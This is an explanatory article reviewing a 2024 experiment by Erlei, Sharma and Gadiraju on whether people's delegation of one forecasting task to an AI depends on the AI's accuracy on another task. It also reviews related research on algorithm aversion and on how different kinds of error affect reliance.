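# Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration: The 2024 Study by Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju

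## The question and the experiment

In research on how people work with AI, choice independence is the requirement that a person's decision to do a task or leave it to an AI system should depend on how well each of them does that task, and not on how well the AI does an unrelated one. If a doctor finds that a diagnostic program is reliable on flu and allergies but poor on epilepsy, choice independence implies that its record on epilepsy is no reason to stop using it for flu.

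Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024), in *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether people meet the requirement. Alexander Erlei is an economist at the University of Göttingen, Abhinav Sharma worked at the Indian Institute of Information Technology in Guwahati, and Ujwal Gadiraju is a computer scientist at Delft University of Technology who studies how people rely on AI. In an online experiment, they gave 611 people two forecasting tasks and an AI that could do either, and varied how good the AI was at each. They preregistered the experiment, filing their plan before collecting the data, and presented it at CHI, the main academic conference on human-computer interaction. They found that people do not judge the AI task by task, though even the direction of the effect varied with the task.

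The question matters most to people who decide what an AI should be good at. If choice independence holds, a developer can tune a system for the tasks people do badly and tolerate errors on tasks people will do themselves. If it doesn't hold, those errors also change how much people use the system for the tasks it does well. Erlei and colleagues knew of no earlier test of choice independence in work on forecasting, delegation or advice.

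### Delegation and appropriate reliance

Delegating a task to an AI means letting its answer replace one's own. In the 2024 experiment, people delegated without first seeing the AI's answer. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) distinguish this decision from adoption, where a person sees an AI's suggestion and then decides what to do with it. They recorded 387 delegation and 1,440 adoption decisions by expert players who teamed up with AI agents in a question-answering game. Unlike someone considering a suggestion they have seen, a person who delegates blind can't check the answer against what they know. They have only their opinion of the AI to go on, so an impression formed on another task can influence them more.

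Appropriate reliance, or calibrated reliance, means relying on the AI when, and only when, it is more accurate than oneself. People can rely on it too little or too much. The players Gor and colleagues observed did both, passing over correct AI suggestions in 3.9% of opportunities and following misleading ones in 1.7%.

Much of the research concerns people who rely too little on algorithms. Algorithm aversion means choosing a less accurate human forecast over a more accurate algorithm, often after seeing the algorithm err. *The Tragedy of Algorithm Aversion* gives a 2018 definition by the psychologists Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who describe people failing to use superior algorithms "after learning that they are imperfect". That definition concerns imperfection on the task at hand. Erlei and colleagues instead looked for a spillover, a change in reliance or belief on one task caused by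 the AI's performance on another.

### The independence axiom

The requirement takes its name from expected utility theory, the standard economic account of rational choice under uncertainty. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms will choose as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. Independence is one of the four. Write *p*X + (1−*p*)Z for a gamble that gives X with probability *p* and Z otherwise. The axiom is then:

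If a person prefers X to Y, they also prefer *p*X + (1−*p*)Z to *p*Y + (1−*p*)Z, for any Z and any *p* above zero.

The reasoning behind it is that the choice between X and Y matters only if Z does not come up, and the person has already decided which of the two they prefer.

People break the axiom in some well-known cases. The economist Maurice Allais designed the most famous in 1953. He first offered a choice between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many people take the certain million. He then offered a choice between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, and many of the same people choose the chance of $5 million. The only difference is that both options in the first problem include an 89% chance of $1 million, which the second problem replaces with nothing. This 89% chance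 is Z, and changing it flips these people's preference between X and Y. It is less clear how common such violations are outside specially built gambles. Erlei and colleagues cite replications in which some of them proved fragile, and evidence that a good share of people do respect the axiom.

In Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju's own experiment, people forecast how much water two crops need, one easy to predict and one hard. Nobody knows in advance how far a forecast will miss, so the researchers treat the AI's forecast for a crop as one gamble (X) and the person's own forecast as another (Y). The person's earnings on the other crop are Z. People always choose between themselves and the AI, and only the AI's accuracy on the other crop changes. This differs from the decoy effect, in which adding a third, inferior option makes one of the original two more attractive.

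How well the experiment matches the axiom depends on how the experimenters paid people. They drew one of each person's ten official rounds at random and paid a bonus on it. A perfect prediction earned 35 coins, and each point of error took off one coin. Fourteen coins were worth £1, so one prediction could earn at most £2.50. Suppose only one crop in that round counted, chosen at random. Then delegating the easy crop affects income only if that crop is drawn, and the person really is choosing between *p*X + (1−*p*)Z and *p*Y + (1−*p*)Z.

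If both crops counted, income would be a sum, X + Z or Y + Z, and the axiom does not cover sums. Suppose someone wants at least 40 coins in total and can choose either a sure 30 from the easy crop or an even chance of 35 or 20. If the hard crop brings in 10 coins, the sure 30 reaches the target, but if it brings in 5, only the gamble can. This person would change their choice on the easy crop because of the hard crop, without breaking any axiom.

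Erlei and colleagues do not say which payment rule applied, but the average bonus of £2.03 suggests that only one crop determined the bonus. It equals about 28 of a possible 35 coins, which means a miss of six or seven points. If each crop had earned its own 35 coins, the same bonus would mean an average miss of about 21 points per crop, and neither the people nor the AI did that badly in any condition. If both misses had been deducted from the same 35 coins, together they would have come to less than seven points on average, which is too low for an experiment where most of the AIs were poor at one crop. So the payment rule probably fits the axiom, though this is an inference from the payouts.

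A second condition, according to the authors, is that performance on one task has no informative value for choices on the other. The axiom is about preferences between gambles whose odds are given. Someone who sees the AI fail on the hard crop may conclude that it is probably worse at the easy crop too. That person has revised their estimate of X and may then prefer Y without inconsistency, but Erlei and colleagues still count them as violating independence. Their notion is broader than von Neumann and Morgenstern's, and it is fair only to the extent that people had already seen enough of the AI on the easy crop to have little left to learn from the hard one. The authors also note that forecasters, unlike gamblers, influence their own accuracy, may know more about one option than the other, and tend to be overconfident.

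### What the participants did

Participants played a farmer with one hectare of each of two invented crops. Meemmaseed was the easy crop and Vussanut the hard one. In every round they saw three numbers (hours of sunshine, average temperature in Fahrenheit and wind speed in km/h) and predicted each crop's need for water in thousands of gallons. Two formulas, which participants never saw, produced the right answers:

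- Easy crop: need = 40 + 0.1 × sunshine + 0 × temperature + 0.9 × wind + noise
- Hard crop: need = 40 + 0.15 × sunshine + 0.55 × temperature − 0.3 × wind + noise

Sunshine ranged from 1 to 18, temperature from 32 to 108 and wind from 5 to 61, with every value in each range equally likely.

The experimenters made one crop, Meemmaseed, easy by giving people a hint. They said that temperature does not affect it and that wind affects it strongly, so people should watch the third number and ignore the second. The hint provides most of the solution, since a forecast of 41 + 0.9 × wind is always within one point of the truth before noise. For Vussanut they gave no hint, and people had to discover that temperature can raise the need by up to 42 points across its range while wind can lower it by up to 17. Erlei and colleagues call the easy crop the "human expertise domain" and the hard one the "complementary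 expertise domain". The expertise consists of a line or two of advice, and they acknowledge that real experts might behave differently.

Everyone first had to answer four comprehension questions correctly within three attempts. The experimenters then assigned them at random to one of six versions of the experiment. At the start people knew nothing about the AI's accuracy, only that it worked from the same three numbers they had. The rest ran in this order:

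1. **Twenty example rounds.** For each crop, people studied a table with the weather, the actual need, the AI's prediction and the size of its miss. A graph plotted the AI's errors on both crops.
2. **Ten training rounds, unpaid.** People predicted both crops, then saw their own prediction, the AI's prediction and the right answer side by side. They could reopen the tables and the graph at any time.
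3. **Ten official rounds, any of which could decide the bonus.** People predicted both crops and then chose, separately for each crop, whether to keep their own prediction or delegate to the AI. They did not see the AI's prediction and got no feedback.

Each person therefore made twenty delegation choices, ten per crop, and everything they knew about the AI came from the thirty earlier rounds. At the end, they filled in a questionnaire about their confidence in themselves and in the AI, trust in the system, attitude to risk, comfort with numbers and some personal details.

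### Noise, systematic errors and the six conditions

The noise term stands for what no forecaster can predict, and it came in two kinds. Steady noise fell anywhere between −5 and +5 in every round. Rare noise was zero in 80% of rounds and otherwise fell anywhere between −27 and +27. Their average sizes were nearly the same, at 2.5 points for steady noise and 2.7 for rare noise (an average of 13.5 points in a fifth of rounds).

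The best-possible AI used the true formula, so its only errors came from noise. No one could beat it in the long run, so a participant who wanted the largest expected bonus should always have delegated to it. The flawed AIs also had a systematic error on one crop. Under steady noise, they made the best possible prediction half the time, and the other half they added an error of 24 points on the easy crop or 30 on the hard one. Under rare noise, they added an error in every round, of 10 to 14 points on the easy crop or 13 to 17 on the hard one. In both environments, the added error averaged 12 points on the easy crop and 15 on the hard one. The authors made it three points larger on the hard crop because people in a pilot had done 2.5 to 4.5 points worse there.

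| Noise | AI on the easy crop | AI on the hard crop | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Best possible | Best possible | 102 |
| Steady | Best possible | Off by a further 30 in half of rounds | 103 |
| Steady | Off by a further 24 in half of rounds | Best possible | 100 |
| Rare | Best possible | Best possible | 101 |
| Rare | Best possible | Off by a further 13–17 in every round | 100 |
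| Rare | Off by a further 10–14 in every round | Best possible | 105 |

Erlei and colleagues call an AI that errs only on the hard crop a substitute, because it is good at what people can already do. They call an AI that errs only on the easy crop a complement. If choice independence holds, people should delegate the easy crop equally often to the substitute and to the AI that is good at both crops, because the two perform the same on the easy crop. Likewise, they should delegate the hard crop equally often to the complement and to the AI that is good at both. The study tests each prediction with two kinds of noise, for four tests in total.

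The design always pairs steady noise with large, intermittent systematic errors, and rare noise with moderate, constant ones. If people react differently to a flawed AI in the two environments, the difference could therefore come from the noise, the kind of systematic error, or both.

### One round, worked through

Suppose the screen shows sunshine of 10, a temperature of 70 and wind of 30. Before noise, the easy crop needs 40 + 1 + 0 + 27 = 68, and the hard crop needs 40 + 1.5 + 38.5 − 9 = 71. The best possible AI predicts exactly these numbers.

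Suppose the noise is steady and comes out at +3 for the easy crop and −4 for the hard one, so that the true needs are 71 and 67. The AI's prediction is then 3 points off for the easy crop, which earns 32 coins (£2.29) if that crop counts, and 4 points off for the hard one, which earns 31 coins (£2.21) if that one does. A participant who guessed 60 for the easy crop missed by 11 and would earn 24 coins (£1.71) by keeping the guess. If the AI also has its systematic error on the hard crop, and the error pushes the prediction upwards, the AI still predicts 71 in half of such rounds. In the other half it predicts 101, which is 34 points off and earns one coin, about 7p. On the easy crop, delegating still earns 32 coins and keeping the guess still earns 24.

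Under rare noise, the same weather usually means that the crops need exactly 68 and 71, and the best-possible AI earns the full £2.50. An AI with a systematic error of 15 on the hard crop predicts 86 instead of 71 and earns 20 coins (£1.43) in each of these rounds. Occasionally, a large shock changes a crop's need. If it lowers the hard crop's need by 20, to 51, even the best-possible AI earns only 15 coins (£1.07).

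### The sample and its accuracy

Erlei and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Participants were native English speakers living in the United States or Britain who had completed at least 50 earlier tasks on the site and had an approval rating of 90% or more; 41% were women. The researchers excluded nobody after collecting the data. The study took about twenty minutes and paid a base of £1.50, which with the average bonus came to roughly £10.50 an hour.

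Average misses in the official rounds, in points, were as follows.

| Noise and AI | Easy crop: people | Easy crop: AI | Hard crop: people | Hard crop: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, good at both | 7.80 | 2.51 | 12.03 | 2.46 |
| Steady, errs on hard crop | 8.25 | 2.51 | 12.79 | 16.58 |
| Steady, errs on easy crop | 8.88 | 13.86 | 12.68 | 2.54 |
| Rare, good at both | 9.11 | 2.49 | 13.79 | 2.63 |
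| Rare, errs on hard crop | 9.34 | 3.06 | 13.93 | 17.77 |
| Rare, errs on easy crop | 8.80 | 14.49 | 13.59 | 2.48 |

The hint helped people do four or five points better on the easy crop, but they still fell well short of what it made possible. The best-possible AI beat them comfortably on both crops. The rare-noise and steady-noise environments differed more in training than in the official rounds. In training, the best-possible AI missed by an average of about 3.6 points with rare noise and 2.5 with steady noise, so people in the rare-noise conditions saw it perform slightly worse while they were forming their opinion of it.

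Given these figures, appropriate reliance would have meant delegating every time for almost everyone whose AI was good at both crops. On the easy crop, the AI outperformed 95% of them under steady noise and all of them under rare noise, and nobody beat it on the hard crop. Where the AI had a systematic error, most people were better off on their own, but it still outperformed 22% of people on the easy crop and about a quarter on the hard crop.

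## How AI errors on one crop changed reliance on the other

When the AI was poor at the hard crop, people delegated the easy crop less often, although its predictions for the easy crop were just as good. Errors on the easy crop made no significant difference to how often people delegated the hard crop under steady noise, but under rare noise people delegated the hard crop more often than they did to an AI that was good at both.

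The table shows all four tests. In every row the AI makes the best possible predictions for the crop in question, so choice independence requires the two percentages to be equal. The last two columns give the estimated change in the chance of delegating, in percentage points.

| Noise and crop delegated | AI good at both | AI errs on the other crop | t-test | Regression | Regression with controls |
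|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, easy crop | 46% | 35% | t = 2.13, p = 0.034 | −7.6, p < 0.01 | −6.9, p < 0.05 |
| Rare, easy crop | 52% | 41% | t = 2.09, p = 0.038 | −5.6, not significant | −5.8, p < 0.05 |
| Steady, hard crop | 78% | 73% | t = 1.23, p = 0.22 | −5.6, not significant | −7.2, not significant |
| Rare, hard crop | 71% | 82% | t = −2.45, p = 0.015 | +11.8, p < 0.05 | +12.5, p < 0.01 |

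The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the AI's performance on the other crop had no effect. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when p is below 0.05. The t-tests compare people's average delegation shares in two groups. Erlei and colleagues report no correction for running four t-tests, and none would be significant under the simplest correction, which divides the 0.05 threshold by four. They rely mainly on the regressions, which use all ten choices each person made about a crop, allow for differences in people's willingness to delegate, and correct for multiple testing. The version with controls also accounts for attitude to risk and comfort with numbers.

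The fall in reliance on the easy crop under steady noise and the rise on the hard crop under rare noise are fairly solid results. The fall on the easy crop under rare noise is less certain, because it is significant in the corrected regression only when the controls are included. The controls hardly change the estimate, so the result is borderline with or without them. The regressions also give smaller falls on the easy crop, of six to eight points, than the 11 in the raw percentages. For the hard crop under steady noise, the estimated fall has a standard error of about four points, which is too imprecise to establish a fall or to rule out one as large as on the easy crop.

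### The rise on the hard crop

Erlei and colleagues did not expect the rise, and its cause is not settled. The kind of noise and the kind of systematic error changed together, so either could have produced it. They link the effect to moderate, constant systematic errors in their results, but in their discussion they link it to an environment that lets the AI make many perfect predictions, as rare noise did.

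In the abstract, Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju omit the restriction to one environment and write as if errors on the easy task generally raised reliance on the hard one. Their estimates are evidence against a general effect. The regression results for the two environments differ by about 17 points, with a standard error of about five, so chance alone is unlikely to explain why the rise appeared in only one.

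A contrast effect may explain part of this, but it can't explain all of it. People saw the results for both crops on the same screen during training, and a run of perfect predictions may look more impressive beside a run of poor ones. Under rare noise, people expressed more confidence in the AI's hard-crop predictions when it erred on the easy crop, even though they rated the system as a whole less reliable and less trustworthy. But when the AI was usually perfect on the easy crop and poor on the hard one, people delegated the easy crop to it less, despite the same contrast.

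Another account of how people judge AI predicts a fall in reliance on the other crop. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) argue that people assume AI finds difficult what humans find difficult, so they take failure on a task humans find easy as strong evidence of low ability. In one experiment, 911 people predicted whether ChatGPT would solve a maths problem and then learned how it had done on a different one. They lowered their expectations more if it had failed on a problem that people find easy. On this account, errors on the easy crop should have reduced reliance the most.

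Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, expected something similar but did not find it in people's behaviour. They showed 577 people an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams, with one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. People then bid for the chance to use the tool. More errors led to lower bids, but errors on simple diagrams did not lower them significantly more than errors on complex ones (the average bids were 23 and 25 cents respectively). The experiment measured willingness to use the tool in general, so it did not test for spillover from one kind of diagram to the other.

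People's confidence in themselves may explain why the AI's errors on the easy crop did so little to reduce reliance on it for the hard crop in the farming experiment. A quarter of participants had no confidence in their own predictions for the hard crop, compared with 5% for the easy one. People with so little confidence in themselves can lose a good deal of trust in an AI and still prefer its predictions to their own. On the easy crop, 40% had at least a fair amount of confidence in themselves, so a small loss of trust in the AI could lead them to rely on themselves instead. This would explain why reliance on the AI did not clearly fall for the hard crop, but not why it might rise.

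### Whether spillover is a mistake

Spillover can be rational, because a system's failure at one job can be evidence of how well it does a similar one. For example, someone whose accountant makes a mistake on one tax return has reason to check the others.

This reasoning is most persuasive when people know little about the task. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) models an AI whose reliability varies sharply between neighbouring tasks. Users who can't see how reliable it is on a given task must decide whether to use it at all from its general quality, so a failure elsewhere is useful information to them. If users can see its reliability on each task, they can choose the tasks where it works, and may benefit from an AI that the first group would be right to reject.

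The participants in the farming experiment were much closer to the second group, because they had seen thirty rounds of the AI's results for each crop. Under steady noise, a participant might have suspected that the AI had the same kind of flaw on the easy crop as on the hard one, a large error in half of all rounds. The chance of such an AI making no large error in thirty rounds is 0.5 to the 30th power, or about one in a billion. Under rare noise, the flawed AI was off by at least ten points before noise in every round, so a single exact prediction would practically rule the flaw out.

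Participants did not know what kinds of flaw the AI could have, so it is fairer to judge them by a more forgiving calculation. In training under steady noise, participants whose AI erred on the hard crop missed the easy crop by about 9 points on average. The AI missed the easy crop by 2.5 points and the hard crop by 17. Suppose a person estimates the AI's accuracy on the easy crop from its record on both crops, giving the hard crop less weight, and that the twenty example rounds resembled the training rounds. To expect the AI to miss the easy crop by 9 points, this person would have to count the thirty hard-crop rounds as about 24 easy-crop rounds, nearly ignoring the difference between the crops.

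The answer changes for a good forecaster. If someone misses the easy crop by only 4 points, keeping their own prediction looks better once they give the hard-crop record the weight of just three or four rounds. The objection therefore has some force for the most accurate participants, who also lose the least by not delegating, but it doesn't justify that choice for the typical participant.

Other experiments suggest that people expect AI's performance to be more uniform than it is. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, asked 203 people to estimate how an AI or another person would score on trivia about art history, video games, cities and maths. People expected the AI's performance to vary less between types of question than another person's. Experience does not always correct this expectation. In a second experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, people made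 sixty choices between a human and an AI on two sets of maths problems, and learned after each choice whether it had succeeded. The AI was better on the hard set and worse on the easy one. When the researchers gave the AI a name and a humanlike manner, 34% of people ended up choosing it for both sets, compared with 15% when they presented it as a black box.

The similarity of the two crops limits how far the farming results generalise. Erlei and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may simply have judged how well the AI predicts irrigation needs, whatever the crop. They argue that this still violates choice independence, which is true on their definition, but this shortcut is much less natural when the tasks have little in common. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 19,000 examples of how people generalise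 from what a language model gets right or wrong. According to Dreyfuss and Raux, that study found that people draw conclusions about physics, but not literature, from a model's performance in maths. Two invented crops that both need water are more like maths and physics than maths and literature. Erlei and colleagues also expect less spillover between tasks as different as classifying images and diagnosing mental illness.

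### Beliefs and choices

People might delegate the easy crop less because they have a biased belief and underestimate how good the AI is at it. Or they might have a biased choice rule, and hold the AI's failures on the other crop against it even though they know it is good at the easy one. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2025) point out in *Mind the Gap!*, a later experiment on writing with AI, that a biased choice rule may improve with experience, but people who misinterpret what they see will have trouble learning from it.

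The questionnaire at the end of the farming experiment gives some evidence on how AI errors on one crop changed reliance on the other. Participants answered the questions about confidence and accuracy separately for each crop, but rated reliability, predictability and trustworthiness only for the AI as a whole.

Under steady noise, when the AI erred on the hard crop, people had less confidence in its predictions for the easy crop, saw a smaller advantage over their own predictions, and delegated less. Under rare noise, neither their confidence nor their accuracy estimates for the easy crop differed significantly, yet delegation fell from 52% to 41%. People did find the AI less reliable and trustworthy overall. They may have understood how good it was at the easy crop but still delegated less because of their general distrust, which would be a biased choice rule.

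This conclusion is tentative. A difference that isn't significant may still exist, especially with about 100 people in each group, and the fall in delegation under rare noise is borderline significant. General distrust also can't fully explain how people delegated, because on the hard crop under rare noise they delegated more to the flawed AI even though they trusted it less.

People answered the questions about their beliefs after making all their choices, and may have adjusted their answers to fit what they had done. That makes the agreement between beliefs and choices under steady noise less informative, but such adjustment cannot easily explain the mismatch under rare noise. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) later ran an experiment with a three-task assistant, reported in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. They collected beliefs as people went along and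 found that these do carry over between tasks.

### What the spillover cost

The loss from spillover was small. Under steady noise, people whose AI was good at both crops missed the easy crop by 7.8 points, compared with 2.5 for the AI, so they lost about 5.3 coins on each prediction they made themselves instead of delegating. If people delegate 11 percentage points less often, they lose 0.11 × 5.3, or about 0.6 coins (4 pence) per prediction. With the regression's smaller estimate of 7.6 percentage points, the loss is about 0.4 coins.

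People's general reluctance to delegate cost them more than the spillover did. Even when the AI was good at both crops, they made 54% of the easy-crop predictions themselves, at a cost of about 2.9 coins (20 pence) per prediction. Spillover added about a fifth to that loss.

These figures assume that the predictions people kept were of average accuracy. If better forecasters were more likely to keep their own predictions, both costs are lower.

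The same calculation for rare noise gives a loss of about 0.7 coins on the easy crop. On the hard crop, where the AI outperformed people by a much wider margin, the rise in delegation was worth about 1.2 coins per prediction. This rise violates choice independence, but it moved people closer to appropriate reliance.

### Consequences for specialised AI

Erlei and colleagues conclude that tuning an AI for the tasks people do badly, as developers may want to do, is "not a neutral process", because the AI's performance on one task can change how much people use it for another.

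It is uncertain how far this applies outside the experiment, because real experts may know the limits of their own strengths better than people given a short hint. Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju cite evidence that people with market experience violate choice independence less. They also tested only errors large enough to make the AI worse than most people at the affected crop. Smaller errors, such as those that might remain in a commercial product, may not affect reliance on the AI for the other crop at all.

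In the experiment, the evidence for Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju's conclusion comes mainly from the easy crop. People delegated it more often to an AI that was also good at the hard crop. A developer who fixes a system's errors on a task people find hard may therefore lead them to use it more on a task they find easy, too. This is welcome if the system is good at the easy task, as it was here.

Developers may also consider letting a system get worse at tasks people do well to make it better at tasks they do badly. Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju suggest that strongly complementary systems might even benefit from this trade-off. The experiment gives no clear sign that this reduces reliance on the system for the hard task, but the only evidence that it increases reliance is the unexplained rise under rare noise.

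## How the kind of error changed reliance

In the farming experiment, noise made people's own forecasts worse by as much as the AI's, so it was no reason to avoid the AI, whereas systematic error affected only the AI. Either kind of error could be smaller and occur in every round, or larger and occur only in some.

Erlei and colleagues conclude that people tend to "punish continuous AI errors stronger than large but rare ones". Their results for systematic errors on the easy crop fit this conclusion, but their results for noise on the hard crop weakly suggest the opposite.

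### Steady and rare noise

The best test of the effect of noise compares the two groups whose AI was good at both crops, because only the noise differed between them. The researchers preregistered this comparison as exploratory, without predicting a result.

Under rare noise, people delegated the easy crop more (52% against 46%) and the hard crop less (71% against 78%). Neither difference is significant in the basic regressions, which estimate a rise of 1.6 percentage points on the easy crop and a fall of 2.4 on the hard one. With controls for attitude to risk and comfort with numbers, the fall on the hard crop is 2.6 points and just reaches significance. Erlei and colleagues call the evidence "moderate", which is generous because the estimate is only twice its standard error and would probably not remain significant after a correction for multiple testing.

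Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju attribute the fall in reliance to people's confidence in themselves. On a five-point scale, people rated their confidence in their own hard-crop predictions at 2.08 under steady noise and 2.42 under rare noise (p = 0.016). Yet they predicted worse under rare noise, missing by 13.8 points on average, compared with 12.0 under steady noise. The AI's average miss differed by less than 0.2 points between the two conditions, so the noise itself explains little of this gap.

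Under rare noise, people trying to work out how the weather affects the hard crop usually saw answers that followed the formula exactly. This may have made it easier to find a rule, or to believe they had found one. Under steady noise, even the correct rule would rarely have matched the answers exactly. On the easy crop, people already had a hint, so the noise mattered less to their confidence. This account is plausible, but the experiment did not test whether confidence caused the difference in delegation. People also rated their confidence only after making their choices.

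### The chance of a perfect forecast

Earlier research offers a different reason why noise might matter. Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, ran nine studies with 4,820 participants, who used the best possible algorithm less when outcomes were harder to predict. They propose that people have diminishing sensitivity to error, so the difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 feels larger than the difference between being off by 10 and off by 12. People would therefore prefer whichever forecaster seems more likely to be almost exactly right. According to Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, people in the experiments turned to their own forecasts as uncertainty rose, even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average.

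Suppose a miss of *e* points in the farming experiment causes displeasure of *e* to the power α. If α is 1, only the average miss matters, and the best-possible AI causes an average displeasure of 2.5 under steady noise and 2.7 under rare noise. If α is ½, displeasure is the square root of the miss, so large misses count for less relative to their size. Average displeasure is then about 1.5 under steady noise but only 0.7 under rare noise, where most misses are zero. People with diminishing sensitivity should therefore find the AI much more attractive under rare noise.

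On the hard crop they apparently did not. This doesn't refute Dietvorst and Bharti, because they varied the amount of uncertainty, while the farming experiment kept the average amount about the same and varied how it was spread over the rounds. People also compare the AI's chance of a perfect forecast with their own. Rare noise makes perfect forecasts possible for both, so people who overestimate how well they understand the hard crop may expect to be exactly right too.

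A later experiment changed the model's errors without changing the noise. Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, asked 501 people to predict a number from three inputs. After twenty practice rounds, they chose whether their own prediction or a statistical model's would determine their bonus. One group's model was always off by one, while the other's was exactly right half the time and off by two the other half. Both models yielded the same average bonus, and only 2% of participants outperformed their model during practice. In the first group 36% used the model, compared with 51% in the second.

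People will give up only so much for a chance of perfection. In another of Dietvorst's experiments, 92% preferred a model that was always off by one to a model that was perfect in two rounds out of ten and off by four or eight in the rest.

### Systematic errors on the delegated crop

To measure how people reacted to systematic errors, Erlei and colleagues compared the AI that was good at both crops with one that erred on the crop being delegated. Both made the best possible predictions for the other crop, so spillover between crops cannot explain the difference. The table shows the percentage of predictions people delegated. The last column is the average for the two groups with the flawed AI, weighted by group size.

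| Crop and noise | Best-possible AI | Flawed AI: people more accurate than it | Flawed AI: people less accurate than it | Flawed AI: everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, steady | 46% | 20% | about 55% | 28% |
| Easy, rare | 52% | 10% | about 55% | 20% |
| Hard, steady | 78% | 30% | 56% | 37% |
| Hard, rare | 71% | 25% | 55% | 32% |

People who are more accurate than the flawed AI are right to delegate less, and should never delegate at all. Someone whose predictions for the easy crop are off by 6 points loses about eight coins each time they delegate one to an AI that is off by 14. On the easy crop under rare noise, the more accurate people came close to never delegating.

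People who are less accurate than the flawed AI should still delegate every time. If people's average misses on the hard crop roughly follow a bell curve, the weakest quarter missed by about 20 points under steady noise. The flawed AI missed by 17, so these people gained about three coins each time they delegated. Delegating only 56% of predictions was a mistake, but a smaller one than refusing the best-possible AI, because delegating to that AI would have gained them about 17 coins per prediction.

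On the easy crop, people less accurate than the flawed AI delegated about as often as people with the best-possible AI, so the errors seem to have deterred only those who did better alone. On the hard crop, the less accurate people delegated significantly less than people with the best-possible AI (p = 0.001 under steady noise and 0.04 under rare noise). From this contrast, Erlei and colleagues conclude that people without some expertise cannot properly judge their own accuracy against the AI's.

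But these comparisons involve different kinds of people. The 78% and 71% are averages for everyone who had the best-possible AI, since nobody outperformed it on the hard crop. The 56% and 55% come only from the weakest quarter of those with the flawed AI, about 25 people in each environment. Weak forecasters may delegate more than others to any AI because they know they are weak, or less because they overrate themselves, so the true fall could be larger or smaller than it appears.

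The same problem affects the easy crop. If the weakest forecasters would have delegated 75% of predictions to the best-possible AI, then 55% is a substantial fall, and the errors deterred people who should have delegated. A fairer test would compare how often the weakest quarter of people delegated to each AI, and the researchers have published the data needed for this.

The less accurate people also delegated about 55% of predictions on both crops. The apparent contrast arises because people with the best-possible AI delegated the hard crop far more than the easy one. A more informative comparison is between people who should have delegated to the flawed AI and those who should not have. On the easy crop, the first group delegated 35 percentage points more under steady noise and 45 more under rare noise. On the hard crop, the differences were 26 and 30 points. This somewhat supports the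 idea that people judge themselves better when they have a useful rule, but even without one, they did not respond to the AI's errors indiscriminately.

### Constant and intermittent errors

On the easy crop, people reacted more strongly to the constant systematic error than to the intermittent one, although both averaged 12 points. In the regression, the constant error reduced delegation by an estimated 6.6 percentage points more than the intermittent one did (standard error 3.2). On the hard crop, the estimated difference is 5.2 points in the same direction (standard error 4.9) and is not significant. The two estimates are too close and too imprecise to show that the effect is specific to the easy crop. The raw percentages do suggest a difference between the crops, since delegation of the hard crop fell by about 40 points with either kind of error.

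Erlei and colleagues call the intermittent error "rare", but it occurred in half the rounds. They chose this frequency to keep payments similar to those in their pilot, and acknowledge that a greater contrast might have produced stronger effects. When the systematic error changed, so did the noise. Under rare noise, people usually saw the AI miss by at least ten points in rounds where a perfect forecast was possible, which may have made its flaw look worse.

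Diminishing sensitivity to error could explain the stronger reaction. The AI with the intermittent error came within five points of the truth in half of all rounds, while the AI with the constant error did so in fewer than 4%. Someone who cares most about nearly perfect forecasts would prefer the AI with the intermittent error, even though its bad forecasts were much worse.

How obvious a mistake is can also affect reliance. In *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman found that blatant mistakes, which even people with little expertise confidently recognise, reduced reliance more than equally large mistakes that were harder to spot. The farming experiment showed people the right answers beside the AI's predictions, so neither the 12-point nor the 24-point errors were hard to spot, and the finding may not imply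 that the larger errors would put people off more.

Erlei and colleagues suggest to developers that experts may react more strongly to moderate, constant errors. One borderline estimate from people given a short hint is weak evidence for a claim about doctors or financial advisers. The case for looking at how an AI's errors are distributed, as well as their average size, is stronger. Leffrang and Mueller (2024) also recommend this in *Algorithmic Advice-Taking Beyond MAE*, after studying how people take advice from algorithms with outlying predictions.

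### Errors on easy and hard tasks

People might also mind an error more when the task looks easy. Anthis and colleagues tested this with their diagram-drawing tool. Before each of the tool's ten attempts, participants saw a sketch and a hypothetical user's text prompt, then guessed whether the tool would succeed. They earned 10 cents for each correct guess.

In the bidding that followed, participants had to write the prompts for new diagrams themselves, and a successful diagram earned 50 cents. The computer drew a random price, and a participant whose bid was at least that high paid the price and used the tool. This gives people a reason to bid what they think using the tool is worth. Someone who is indifferent to risk and expects the tool to succeed 60% of the time should bid 30 cents.

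Participants responded only weakly to the number of errors they saw. Those who had seen one error in the ten attempts bid 27 cents on average, compared with 24 cents after three errors and 21 after five. If they had taken the tool's success rate at face value, they would have bid 45 cents after one error and 25 after five. Doubts about their own prompts may have lowered bids, but if these doubts had reduced all bids in proportion, an average of 27 cents after one error would imply 15 after five, rather than the actual 21.

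Errors on simple diagrams lowered people's expectations of how useful AI would be to them significantly more than errors on complex diagrams did (p = 0.036), but they did not lower bids significantly more. Beliefs may therefore have changed without much effect on bids. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watch material about AI bid significantly less after five errors on simple diagrams than after five on complex ones, while those who followed AI more closely did not.

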